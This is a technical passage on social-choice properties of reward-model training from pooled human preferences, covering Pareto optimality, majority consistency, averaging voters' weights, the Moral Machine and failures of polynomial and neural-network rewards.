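Whole-space PMC fails even on the ideal data. Suppose a fraction $p < 1/2$ of the voters have the weights $(0, 1)$ and the rest have $(1, 0)$. The second group decides every majority vote, so PMC requires $\theta$ to point exactly along $(1, 0)$. Hollender and Kraiczy show that loss minimization doesn't return this direction when the groups are nearly equal in size. At $p = 1/2$, swapping the two features leaves the problem unchanged, so the optimal weights on them are equal. The optimum changes continuously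 with $p$, so it must still be close to the diagonal when $p$ is slightly below one half.

On ideal data, the optimum of the Bradley–Terry loss points along the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length one. This average lies in the cone. Here it is proportional to $(1 - p, p)$, so a 51–49 split gives $(0.51, 0.49)$. The majority prefers $(0.9, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$, but these weights give $(0.9, -1)$ a reward of −0.03 and $(0, 0)$ a reward of 0.

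Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure is a fault. PMC requires the output to be $(1, 0)$ when the second group has 51% of the votes and $(0, 1)$ when it has 49%. With 501 voters in one group and 500 in the other, one voter changing groups would turn the collective weights by 90 degrees. They argue that in many applications it is preferable to move gradually from one group's weights to the other's.

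*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) uses the example of a hotel website to argue against letting a majority of the weight decide the whole ranking. If a user sorts hotels by 60% price, 30% reviews and 10% location, Kemeny's rule returns the pure price ranking, because price has more than half the weight. The paper instead recommends squaring each input ranking's number of disagreements with the output before taking the weighted sum. It tests this on six hotels in New Haven whose price and review rankings disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the output follows the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the review ranking on three.

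Training on ideal data divides influence between groups in a similar way. The two groups above disagree on half of all directions. The Bradley–Terry weights match the larger group's preference on 51% of the disputed directions when the split is 51–49, and on 74% when it is 70–30. Under PMC, the larger group's preference would prevail on all of them in both cases.

Whether PMC is desirable depends on what the voters are. Lederer and colleagues accept majority rule for elections and for rankings that are noisy estimates of one true ranking, but object to it when the rankings are criteria that should all count. Written principles are much more like the hotel criteria, so the failure of PMC matters little in Hollender and Kraiczy's setting. It matters more if the voters are members of the public and the developer has promised to follow the majority.

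Whole-space PMC also often requires nothing. With two features and an odd number of voters who agree on some direction, the weights of the middle voter always match the majority. With three features, sometimes no linear reward does. Suppose three voters have the weights $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Two of the three prefer each of the points $(1, 1, -3)$, $(1, -3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1, 1)$ to the origin. A linear reward that agreed with all three majorities would also rank the sum of these points, $(-1, -1, -1)$, above the origin, but every voter ranks it below. No linear reward can match the majority on every pair, so PMC allows any output.

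### Normalizing the comparisons

The theorem suggests that developers could keep their usual training method and change the comparisons. The easier of the two changes is to make all the differences equal in length, by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. This leaves every linear voter's answers unchanged.

Normalization fixes the earlier four-candidate example, in which both trained weights were negative although no voter had a negative weight. The Bradley–Terry weights change from about $(-0.04, -0.14)$ to about $(2.1, 0.4)$, which is in the cone. The unanimous comparison between $s$ and its near-copy $s'$ had a length of only 0.014, and normalizing makes it count as much as any other.

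However, the directions are still unbalanced, because all five disputed comparisons in that example point into the same quarter of the plane. If each of them occurred ten times as often, the normalized weights would be about $(0.85, -0.32)$. These weights still rank $s'$ above $s$, so PO holds on the list. But they rank a new response at $(0.1, 1)$ below $s$, even though all three voters would prefer the new response.

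A related method, NormBT, has improved real reward models. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *When Distance Distracts*, measured how much more Bradley–Terry training responds to pairs whose embeddings are far apart. On the reward-model benchmark RewardBench, the closest pairs were in the reasoning category, where a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single mistake. NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between paired embeddings and divides it by that pair's own distance.

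Xie and colleagues tested it with two base models and two sets of 80,000 comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations, and average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. Accuracy fell in some other areas. For example, one model's accuracy on chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

These results show that distance affects what a reward model learns, but they don't test PO. NormBT also isn't the normalization in the theorem. It scales the penalty for each pair but leaves the feature difference inside the penalty at its original length, so a longer difference still reaches a given reward gap with smaller weights. In the ellipse example, dividing each penalty by the length of its feature difference would still reverse the unanimous preference.

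Giving close pairs more influence is also a drawback when their differences are trivial. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates, such as paraphrases, and that comparisons among them add little information. Normalization would treat an annotator's passing preference between two paraphrases as being as large as a preference between a right answer and a wrong one.

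### Balancing the directions

Balancing the directions means giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting more of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Their ideal data would vary equally in every direction, so PCA would find no leading direction.

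Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied PCA to the embedding differences in 550,000 real comparisons and used the resulting directions directly as weight vectors for rewards. With a model that has 2,048 features, the leading direction alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a reward trained on the same data. When they combined several directions to fit a user's preferences, the benefit leveled off at around 100 directions. These results suggest that real comparisons are far from uniform, although they aren't a direct measurement. The embedding came from an existing reward model, whose training may have created a strong leading direction.

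Equal variance wouldn't prove that the data are balanced either. Suppose each comparison varies only one of two features, with half varying each. The variance is the same in every direction, but voters with weights $(1, 4)$ and $(1, 5)$ give exactly the same answers as a voter with weights $(1, 1)$ would. By symmetry, training would favor equal weights. Both voters prefer $(-2, 1)$ to the origin, but equal weights reverse that preference.

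Reweighting can't help if the data contain no pairs of responses whose embeddings differ in a given direction. Developers would then need to add such pairs. Written principles make the pairs easy to label, but someone still has to find texts that differ in the required way.

Balancing the comparisons also requires deciding what counts as balanced. Halpern and colleagues describe a reweighting scheme for near-duplicates, which weights each response by the share of a reference space that lies closer to it than to any other response. When rewards can take any value, this guarantees that adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the result. The guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance measure and reference space. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding has any natural reference distribution for balancing the comparisons.

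The choice matters because the units of a feature are arbitrary. Doubling the second number in every difference of the ideal two-feature data makes the comparisons longer and more common near the second axis, but it only changes the units. Halving the second weight of every voter and of $\theta$ leaves all rewards and the cone condition unchanged. Training on the stretched data therefore satisfies whole-space PO for any voters who differ, even though the directions aren't uniform and the lengths aren't equal.

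Normalizing the stretched comparisons can break this guarantee, because equal lengths help only when the directions are also balanced. Suppose two voters have the weights $(1, 1)$ and a third has $(-0.9, -1)$. All three prefer $(1, -0.95)$ to the origin. The stretched data give weights proportional to $(1, 0.91)$, which preserve this preference. Dividing every difference by its length gives weights of about $(0.59, 0.66)$, which reverse it.

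### How many comparisons would be enough

The theorem applies to infinitely many comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how large a random sample must be to approximate its result. Exact whole-space PO is too strict a target for a finite sample. With three principles and 768 features, for example, weights estimated from random comparisons will almost certainly fall outside the three-dimensional cone that exact PO requires.

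A more realistic target would exclude directions about which some voter is almost indifferent. If all weight vectors are scaled to length one and the trained $\theta$ is less than $m$ away from some vector $\theta^*$ in the cone, then $\theta$ correctly ranks every direction that all voters prefer by at least $m$. The amounts $\lambda_i$ that produce $\theta^*$ add up to at least 1, so $\theta^*$ also gives the direction a score of at least $m$. Moving the weights by less than $m$ changes that score by less than $m$, so it stays positive under $\theta$.

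In 768 dimensions, a voter's lead on a random direction is typically about 0.036. To guarantee the right order on unanimous comparisons with leads of that size, the trained weights must be within about 2 degrees of the cone. A finite-sample bound would show how many comparisons this accuracy requires, and how that number grows when the directions are only roughly uniform.

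## Averaging the voters' weights

Perfectly balanced comparisons lead Bradley–Terry training to the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length one. A developer who has an estimate of every voter's weights can skip the balancing and compute an average directly:

$$\theta = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}.$$

Averaging the voters' weight vectors is about the simplest rule that scores every candidate, including those nobody has seen. A candidate's collective reward is the average of the rewards it gets from the voters' own weights. The average weight vector lies in the cone that the voters' weight vectors generate, so the rule satisfies whole-space PO.

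Averaging can overrule a majority, though. Suppose $a$ has features $(1, 0)$, $b$ has features $(0, 1)$, and three voters have the weights in the table.

| Voter | Weights | Reward of $a$ | Reward of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 8) | 1 | 8 |
| Average | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.67 | 3.33 |

Two of the three voters prefer $a$, so PMC requires $a \succ b$. The average ranks $b$ first because voter 3's lead for $b$ is seven times as large as each other voter's lead for $a$. That is a sensible compromise if voter 3 cares seven times as much, but the ballots record only which candidate each voter prefers.

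### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

The classical argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. He also assumed *Pareto indifference*, which means that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. These assumptions imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

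By Pareto indifference, society's utility for a prospect can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two prospects gives each person the average of their two utilities, and society the average of its two. Society's utility must therefore be a function of the list that preserves averages, and the only such functions are weighted sums plus a constant.

Linear rewards already have this property, since a candidate halfway between two others gets the average of their rewards. Pareto indifference therefore suffices to make $\theta$ a weighted sum of the voters' vectors. The cone condition is the counterpart for PO, and it excludes negative weights.

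One can doubt the premise that society should maximize expected utility. Suppose a single kidney could go to either of two patients with equal claims. Under an equally weighted sum, giving it to the first patient is as good as tossing a coin, but many people would think the coin toss fairer. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. It doesn't require everyone to count equally or provide a common unit for measuring two people's utilities.

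### Welfare from a deployed model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider only weighted sums of the voters' utilities, and cite Harsanyi's theorem as their reason. They then ask what each voter gets from a model that uses a collective $\theta$.

In their setup, the model repeatedly chooses between two responses. If $x$ is the first response's feature vector minus the second's, the model picks the first with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. A voter's welfare is the average utility they gain compared with a coin toss between the responses. This equals $\langle v_i, \psi(\theta) \rangle$, where

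$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle) - \tfrac12\right) x\right]$$

is what they call the model's *impact*, averaged over the pairs it meets in use. Welfare depends on $\theta$ in a complicated way, but it is linear in the impact.

The main theorem shows that the impacts a linear reward can achieve form a convex set without its boundary, which a model can approach but not reach. Each impact comes from exactly one weight vector, ignoring changes to the weights that affect none of the pairs in use. Finding the model with the highest weighted total of welfare is therefore a linear optimization problem over a convex set. The solution is to take the weighted average of the voters' weights and multiply it by larger and larger numbers, so that the model almost always picks the response with the higher average reward.

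In the three-voter example, suppose the model only has to choose between $a$ and $b$. Always choosing $b$ gives the voters −0.5, −0.5 and 3.5 relative to a coin toss, for a total of 2.5. Standard Bradley–Terry training on pooled, anonymous answers does worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it has the same impact as picking a random labeler for each pair and following that person's answer, provided the training pairs are distributed like the pairs the model faces in use. If the voters answer without error, the trained model chooses $a$ two thirds of the time, for a total of −0.83.

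Maximizing the total can leave some voters worse off than a coin toss would, as it does voters 1 and 2. A developer can set a floor on each voter's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best impact under such floors still maximizes a weighted total, with extra weight on the voters who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tried this on chatbot preferences from 2,387 annotators, with responses reduced to 15 features. Both the plain average and standard training left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of annotators' floors caused most of the drop.

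### Majorities too large for the average to overrule

In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) proved in their mean voter theorem that, for a large class of electorates, the average voter's favorite option can't lose to any other option under a 64% majority rule. The exact threshold is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63.2%, so the average can overrule a majority of up to that size.

The theorem covers populations whose weight vectors have a *log-concave* density, meaning that the density's logarithm is concave. Examples include normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions. Log-concave densities have a single peak or plateau, and their tails fall at least exponentially fast.

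Suppose rewards are linear, and let $x = x_a - x_b$ for any two candidates $a$ and $b$. A voter with weights $v$ gives $a$ a lead of $t = \langle v, x \rangle$, which is negative if the voter prefers $b$. The average weights give $a$ a lead of $\bar t$, the mean of the voters' leads. If the average ranks $b$ above $a$, then $\bar t$ is negative, so every voter whose lead is at most $\bar t$ also prefers $b$. These voters occupy a half-space of weight space with the average on its boundary. If the voters' weights have a log-concave density, any such half-space contains at least $1/e$ of the voters, or 36.8%, so at most 63.2% can prefer $a$.

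The figure $1/e$ comes from a one-dimensional calculation. By a theorem of the mathematician András Prékopa, the leads $t$ also have a log-concave density, and so does the function $F(t)$, the share of voters whose lead is at most $t$, have a concave logarithm. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, and $F(t)$ for a randomly chosen voter is uniform between 0 and 1. Therefore

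$$\ln F(\bar t) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\ln F(t)] = \int_0^1 \ln u \, du = -1,$$

which gives $F(\bar t) \geq 1/e$.

This argument holds for any number of features, whether or not anyone has compared $a$ and $b$, so the guarantee extends to new responses. LCPO's guarantees cover only the candidates on the list. Averaging also protects near-unanimous preferences, which LCPO can reverse because of a single dissenter. The threshold is lower for some populations. If the weights are uniform over a convex region with two features, it is 5/9, or 55.6%. If they are normally distributed, half the voters lie on each side of any plane through the average, so the average agrees with every majority.

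If voters form two separate camps, the density of their weights isn't log-concave, and the average can rank two options opposite to how almost all voters do. Suppose 90% of voters have the weights $(0.1, 0.995)$ and 10% have $(-1, 0)$, all of length one. The large group prefers $(1, 0)$ to the origin by 0.1, and the small group prefers the origin by 1. The average has a first weight of −0.01, so it ranks the origin higher, as only the 10% do.

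A weaker guarantee holds for every population. With $d$ features, some weight vector agrees with every majority larger than $d/(d+1)$. Among any $d + 1$ comparisons with such majorities, fewer than one voter in $d + 1$ dissents from each, so at least one voter's weights satisfy them all. The weight vectors that satisfy a given comparison form a half-space. By Helly's theorem, a classical result on convex sets, if every $d + 1$ of these half-spaces have a point in common, then any finite number of them do. A limiting argument extends this to all such comparisons. Economists usually credit the threshold to Joseph Greenberg's 1979 paper on majority rules, which Caplin and Nalebuff cite.

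The weight vector that achieves this need not be the average. With two features the threshold is 67%, yet in the example with two camps the average overruled a 90% majority. With 768 features the threshold is 99.87%, which adds little to PO. The threshold can't be lowered without some assumption about the voters. In the earlier example of 12 voters with rotated rankings of 12 candidates, 11 features are enough to make every ranking feasible, but each majority is exactly 11/12 and no ranking respects them all.

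The mean voter theorem doesn't apply to a set of three written principles, because they are three points in weight space and three points don't have a density. It could apply to a large public whose views vary smoothly.

### The Moral Machine

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known system built on averaged weights, which chooses whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The system uses 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people who visited the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two outcomes they prefer.

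Each outcome has 23 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally. Twenty more each count the victims of one type, such as pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors or dogs. The last is the total number of victims.

The system then fits a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. This model resembles Bradley–Terry but has normally distributed noise. A person with weights $\beta$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ with probability $\Phi(\langle \beta, x - z \rangle)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system averages the 1.3 million weight vectors into one summary model in advance, because a car in a dilemma has no time to evaluate a million models. The car then picks the outcome with the highest score under the summary model.

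Noothigattu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for this design. First, among all models of the same form, the one with averaged weights is closest to the average of the voters' noisy utilities, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Second, the summary model makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant. In a large electorate with rankings drawn from that model, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under plurality, Borda, Copeland and every other rule that treats voters and candidates symmetrically and never penalizes a candidate for gaining support.

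The second result applies to the simulated electorate, which can differ considerably from the real one. In the three-voter example, the average favors $b$ by 1.67, so 95% of the simulated voters would prefer $b$. But applying the Thurstone–Mosteller formula to each real voter's weights gives an average support for $b$ of only 44%. All those rules would choose $b$ in the simulated electorate, while a majority vote based on the three individual models would choose $a$.

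In practice the gap was small. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. With two outcomes, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so averaging went against the majority at most about 2% of the time, and sampling error may explain some of those cases.

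This test takes the individual models as given, but each person answered only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of features. In simulations with 20 features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 74.6% of the time. The team acknowledged that 14 comparisons might be too few for accurate models of individuals. They pointed to later work by Kim and colleagues, which predicts Moral Machine answers more accurately. It assumes that individual weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help to fit each person's model. The team also acknowledged that people may object to features such as gender and profession.

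*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the system's move from describing people's preferences, as the website's creators intended, to automating decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this change of purpose and call it the starting point of their work. They intend the vote only as a last resort, when no technical solution remains and the law doesn't settle the matter.

### How much a minority gets

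Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the averaging step. They consider a majority and a minority, where the members of each group have identical weights. They scale both groups' weights to length one and assume that all comparison directions are equally common. They ask how often averaging produces the minority's preferred choice on pairs where the groups disagree.

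The share of pairs that two weight vectors rank differently equals the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so the minority wins a share of disputes equal to the angle from the majority's vector to the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. The table gives this share for a minority of 30%, and its last column is for an alternative rule, the angular mean.

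| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins, average | Disputes the minority wins, angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 30% |
| 90° | 26% | 30% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% |
| 170° | 4% | 30% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. Bradley–Terry training on perfectly balanced data has the same bias.

Strategic voting makes things worse for the minority. Suppose the majority's true weights are $(1, 0)$ and the minority's are $(0, 1)$. The majority can report $(0.90, -0.43)$, pretending to dislike the feature the minority values. The average then points along $(1, 0)$. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. If the groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium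 exists only when the groups' true weights are less than about 155 degrees apart.

They consider alternatives to averaging. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but with two groups it always returns the majority's vector. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide is proportional and also gives voters no reason to lie, but it depends heavily on chance and doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random voter's choice can lose nearly all the attainable welfare when one person has a strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They didn't find losses that severe in their four real datasets, one of which came from the Moral Machine.

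Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, reply with a rule that is both proportional and deterministic. Their angular mean is the weight vector that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors, weighted by group size. With two groups, it divides the angle between their vectors in proportion to their sizes, so a 30% minority wins exactly 30% of disputes. They prove that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with the angular mean on at least its proportional share of all pairs in the long run, again assuming that every direction is equally common.

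When two groups' vectors are less than 180 degrees apart, the angular mean lies between them, so it satisfies PO. If the groups are exactly opposed, with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the angular mean for a 30% minority is 54 degrees from the majority's vector. It then puts a large weight on the second feature, which neither group cares about. This doesn't violate PO, because the groups never share a preference, but it does violate Harsanyi's Pareto indifference. The minority gets its 30% of disputes only because this irrelevant feature decides some of them.

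Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine, and found the voters similar enough that every rule easily gave them their proportional share. This test is lenient if each participant counts as a separate group, since one person in a thousand is entitled to agreement on only 0.1% of pairs. On subsets of the data selected for more disagreement, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary average. A rule that can adjust its ranking for every new batch of candidates did better still, which suggests that using a single fixed set of weights limits how proportional a rule can be.

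### How long each voter's vector should be

Rankings determine the direction of a weight vector but not its length, and a vector ten times as long counts ten times as much in the average. Someone therefore has to choose the lengths. The next table applies several plausible choices to the three voters from the start of the section, with the same ballots in every row.

| Scale for each voter's weights | Average, in the original units | First place |
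|---|---|---|
| As originally given | (1.67, 3.33) | $b$ |
| Length one | (0.64, 0.63) | $a$ |
| Length one, with the second feature in half-units | (0.73, 0.97) | $b$ |
| First weight equal to 1 | (1, 3) | $b$ |
| Second weight equal to 1 | (1.38, 1) | $a$ |

Feffer et al. and Baharav et al. both scale every vector to length one. This isn't neutral, because length depends on the units of the features. In the third row, the second feature is just on a finer scale, as if a grader had switched from whole points to half-points, and the winner changes.

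The Moral Machine system gets its lengths from the fitted models. Because the Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, people who answer more consistently get longer vectors. Someone whose lead for $a$ is 1 chooses $a$ 84% of the time. Someone with the same preference but twice the noise chooses $a$ 69% of the time, and the model assigns that person a lead of only 0.5. A careful respondent therefore counts for more than a distracted one who cares just as much. With 14 answers and 23 features, the answers may not determine the length. If some weights reproduce all of a person's answers, scaling them up always improves the fit, so the final length depends on when the software stops or on any penalty for large weights.

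The lengths matter more when the vectors point in different directions. If they all point in nearly the same direction, their average does too, whatever their lengths. Wojtowicz and colleagues found roughly this pattern in data on kidney allocation and food donations, where people differed mostly in the size of their fitted weights. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, people differed in direction.

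The mean voter theorem also limits the effect. If the weights have a log-concave density under two different scales, both averages agree with every majority above 63.2%, so they can disagree with each other only on closer votes. Vectors of length one never meet this condition directly, because they lie on the surface of a sphere and have no density in the full space. If the scale instead fixes the weight of a feature that everyone values, as in the last two rows, the theorem applies when the remaining weights have a log-concave density.

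PO does not narrow the choice of scale, because the average stays in the cone for any positive lengths. Whoever sets the lengths can make the average point in any direction strictly inside the cone. With principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the lengths determine how much helpfulness a response may give up for a little more honesty. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, but point out that standard RLHF already involves a similar choice when labelers are selected.

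## Richer reward functions and richer embeddings

Averaging requires an estimate of every voter's weights, which standard training doesn't produce. A developer who wants to keep training on pooled comparisons could make the reward more flexible instead. In the examples where a fitted reward reversed a unanimous preference, two weights had to fit the gaps among four or six candidates, so more flexibility seems likely to help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* names two ways to add flexibility: adding features until the desired ranking becomes feasible, or relaxing the requirement that the reward be linear.

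Hollender and Kraiczy proved that even polynomial rewards and small neural networks can violate Pareto optimality (PO). The voters in their counterexamples are still linear, and the counterexamples need more candidates.

### Polynomial rewards

With two features $x$ and $y$, a quadratic reward has five coefficients, for $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$. (A constant would cancel in every comparison.) Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for any fixed degree $k$, minimizing the loss over all polynomials of degree at most $k$ can violate both PO and PMC. Their theorem requires a loss that is strictly convex and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, which is piecewise linear and therefore not strictly convex.

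The proof extends the earlier four-candidate example, in which training ranked $s$ above its near-copy $s'$ although everyone preferred $s'$. Two voters again have the weights $(1, 0)$ and a third has $(0, 1)$. For quadratics, the construction uses eight candidates:

1. Put $s$ and $s'$ together at the origin and find the best free rewards for the whole list, with $s$ at zero. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the other six candidates get about 0.27, 0.44, 0.62, 0.79, 0.97 and 1.16.
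2. Place the first three of these six at $(1 + r, -1 - 2r)$ and the last three at $(2 + r, -2 - 2r)$, where $r$ is the candidate's best free reward. The function $-x - y$ now gives every candidate exactly that reward.
3. Move $s'$ to $(\delta, \delta)$ for a small $\delta > 0$. All three voters now prefer $s'$ to $s$, and they disagree about every other pair.

After the second step, no reward of any kind can achieve a lower loss than $-x - y$ as long as $s$ and $s'$ share a position. No other quadratic can match that loss. If one did, its difference from $-x - y$ would be a quadratic that is zero at $s$ and at the six other candidates. Those six lie on two parallel lines, three on each. A quadratic with three zeros on a line is zero on the whole line, so the difference would be zero on both lines and therefore a multiple of the product of their equations. That product isn't zero at the origin,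 so the multiple must be zero.

The six candidates therefore determine the best quadratic everywhere, including near $s$, where it falls as either feature rises. Moving $s'$ slightly changes the best fit only slightly, so for small enough $\delta$ the fitted reward of $s'$ is about $2\delta$ below that of $s$. This violates both PO and PMC, the latter because the two identical voters form a majority and the reward $x$ would reproduce their ranking.

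With the candidates in these positions, the quadratic terms don't help, because a linear function already gives the best rewards on the merged list. The only remaining gain would come from changing the reward sharply between two nearly identical points. For degree $k$, the same proof uses $k$ parallel lines with $k + 1$ candidates on each, plus two more candidates, for a total of $k(k+1) + 2$. Setting $k = 1$ gives the four-candidate example.

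A quadratic reward is a linear reward on a longer list of features, with $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ added to the original two. The voters' rewards are still linear on the longer list, with zero weight on the added features. The theorem therefore also shows that a richer frozen embedding can fail to solve the problem.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Neural networks are closer to real reward models than polynomials are. Hollender and Kraiczy consider networks that compute

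$$f(x, y) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{w} \alpha_i \max(0,\; a_i x + b_i y + \eta_i).$$

Each of the $w$ terms is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other. The network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at these lines, and $w$ lines cut the plane into at most $q = 1 + w + w(w-1)/2$ regions. For every width $w \ge 2$, the theorem gives a finite limit on the size of the parameters for which loss minimization can violate PO. The conditions on the loss are the same as for polynomials, and two features and three voters are again enough for a violation.

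The proof also fixes the fitted function near one pair and then moves a member of that pair. It starts from a target network whose output depends only on $x + y$. The output is constant where $x + y$ is positive and gets steeper in each of $w$ successive strips below zero, with slopes of $-1$, $-M$, $-M^2$ and so on for some $M > 1$. Each strip contains $3q$ candidates, placed so that the target gives them their best free rewards.

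Any other network of width $w$ that gives the candidates the same rewards has at most $q$ flat pieces, so in each strip at least three candidates lie on the same piece. No three candidates are on a line, so the rewards of these three determine the piece's slope, and the network must have the target's slope somewhere in every strip. The slope in any region is the sum of the contributions of the units active there. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, except for finitely many values of $M$, $w$ units can produce all $w$ slopes only if their lines are all parallel to the strips.

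Changing the slope from one strip to the next then takes at least $w - 1$ of the lines. The single remaining unit can't bend the surface near the chosen pair, because a second unit would have to bend it back. Every best network therefore falls at the same rate as $-x - y$ around that pair. Moving one member of the pair by $\delta$ in the first feature and $2\delta$ in the second makes all the voters prefer it, but lowers its reward by about $3\delta$. The larger group's ballot is again the majority ranking, so the example also violates PMC.

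The limit on the parameters is there because a network's total loss, unlike a polynomial's, isn't convex in its parameters. A polynomial's reward is linear in its coefficients, so the total loss is convex in them, and a best fit within a bounded range of coefficients is the best fit overall. Without a limit, the proof couldn't rule out an extremely steep network that separates the pair however close its members are. Any larger finite limit also works, but the pair may have to be closer together.

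The table gives the number of candidates in each proof. Shorter counterexamples may exist.

| Degree or width | Candidates for polynomials | Candidates for networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 | 66 |
| 10 | 112 | 1,683 |
| 100 | 10,102 | 1,515,303 |

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that, with suitable limits on the parameters, the same failure occurs for networks of any fixed depth and width on a frozen embedding and for transformers of any fixed architecture, but nobody has proved this. The proof for one hidden layer counts flat pieces in a plane, and a counterexample for a transformer would have to consist of actual texts. Both theorems also describe what happens at the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent on a network may not reach.

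### Enough capacity for a given list

In each theorem, the reward class is fixed before the candidates are chosen. If the candidates are chosen first, a developer can pick a reward class that avoids the failure. For example, a cubic reward function can assign any rewards to the eight candidates above. The cubic that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss therefore ranks them by Borda count, which puts $s'$ above $s$. But cubics fail on a different list, which has 14 candidates.

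A network can fit any rewards on a finite list of candidates with few parameters. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can take any values on $n$ points with $d$ features. A network with 27 hidden units and 56 weights can therefore fit any rewards on the 27 candidates for which a network of width 2 fails. But a network of width 27 fails on another list, for which the proof uses 30,702 candidates.

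Quadratic rewards on a text embedding also have a large capacity, with 296,064 coefficients for 768 features. OpenAI's 33,000 prompts, with at most nine responses each, give at most 264,000 independent reward differences within prompts. If the responses are in general position, a quadratic could fit all of these differences, whereas a linear reward could fit 768. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss would then satisfy PO on that dataset if every voter compared every pair of responses to the same prompt. PMC could still fail, as it does with free rewards.

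The theorems rule out a guarantee of PO that holds for every list, however long. They don't show that large reward models violate PO on their training data, because such models have billions of parameters, far more than they need to fit the responses in that data. Like the theorem for linear rewards, the theorems also don't show how common violations are.

A reward that satisfies PO by fitting every candidate separately may be a poor guide to new responses. In the eight-candidate example, the best free rewards put $s'$ above $s$ by about 0.56. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the two candidates are only 0.014 apart, so on average the cubic must rise between them about 28 times as steeply as $-x - y$ falls. The training list doesn't determine whether the cubic keeps rising beyond $s'$ or turns down again. For these voters, whole-space PO would require the reward to rise whenever both features do, everywhere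 in the plane, and fitting the list perfectly doesn't ensure this.

### What an embedding merges

All these results assume that the embedding gives different responses different features. If it gives two responses the same features, they tie under every reward computed from those features. This violates PO when the voters unanimously prefer one of the two.

In 2026, researchers worked out how merging affects the training loss when the reward can be any function of the embedding. Let $p(a, b)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, and let $\tilde p(a, b)$ be the average of $p$ over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from $(a, b)$. Let $q(a, b)$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that a reward $r$ gives for the same preference. Compared with a perfect prediction for every pair, the reward's extra Bradley–Terry loss is exactly

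$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\big], \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1 - p)\ln\frac{1 - p}{1 - q},$$

where the averages run over the pairs in the data. The function $D$ is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The first term, the *merging loss*, is the information that the embedding discards. The second, the *agreement cost*, comes from fitting the remaining probabilities with a single reward per response. The formula holds because $q$ is the same for all the pairs that the embedding merges, so only the average of $p$ over those pairs affects how well $q$ fits.

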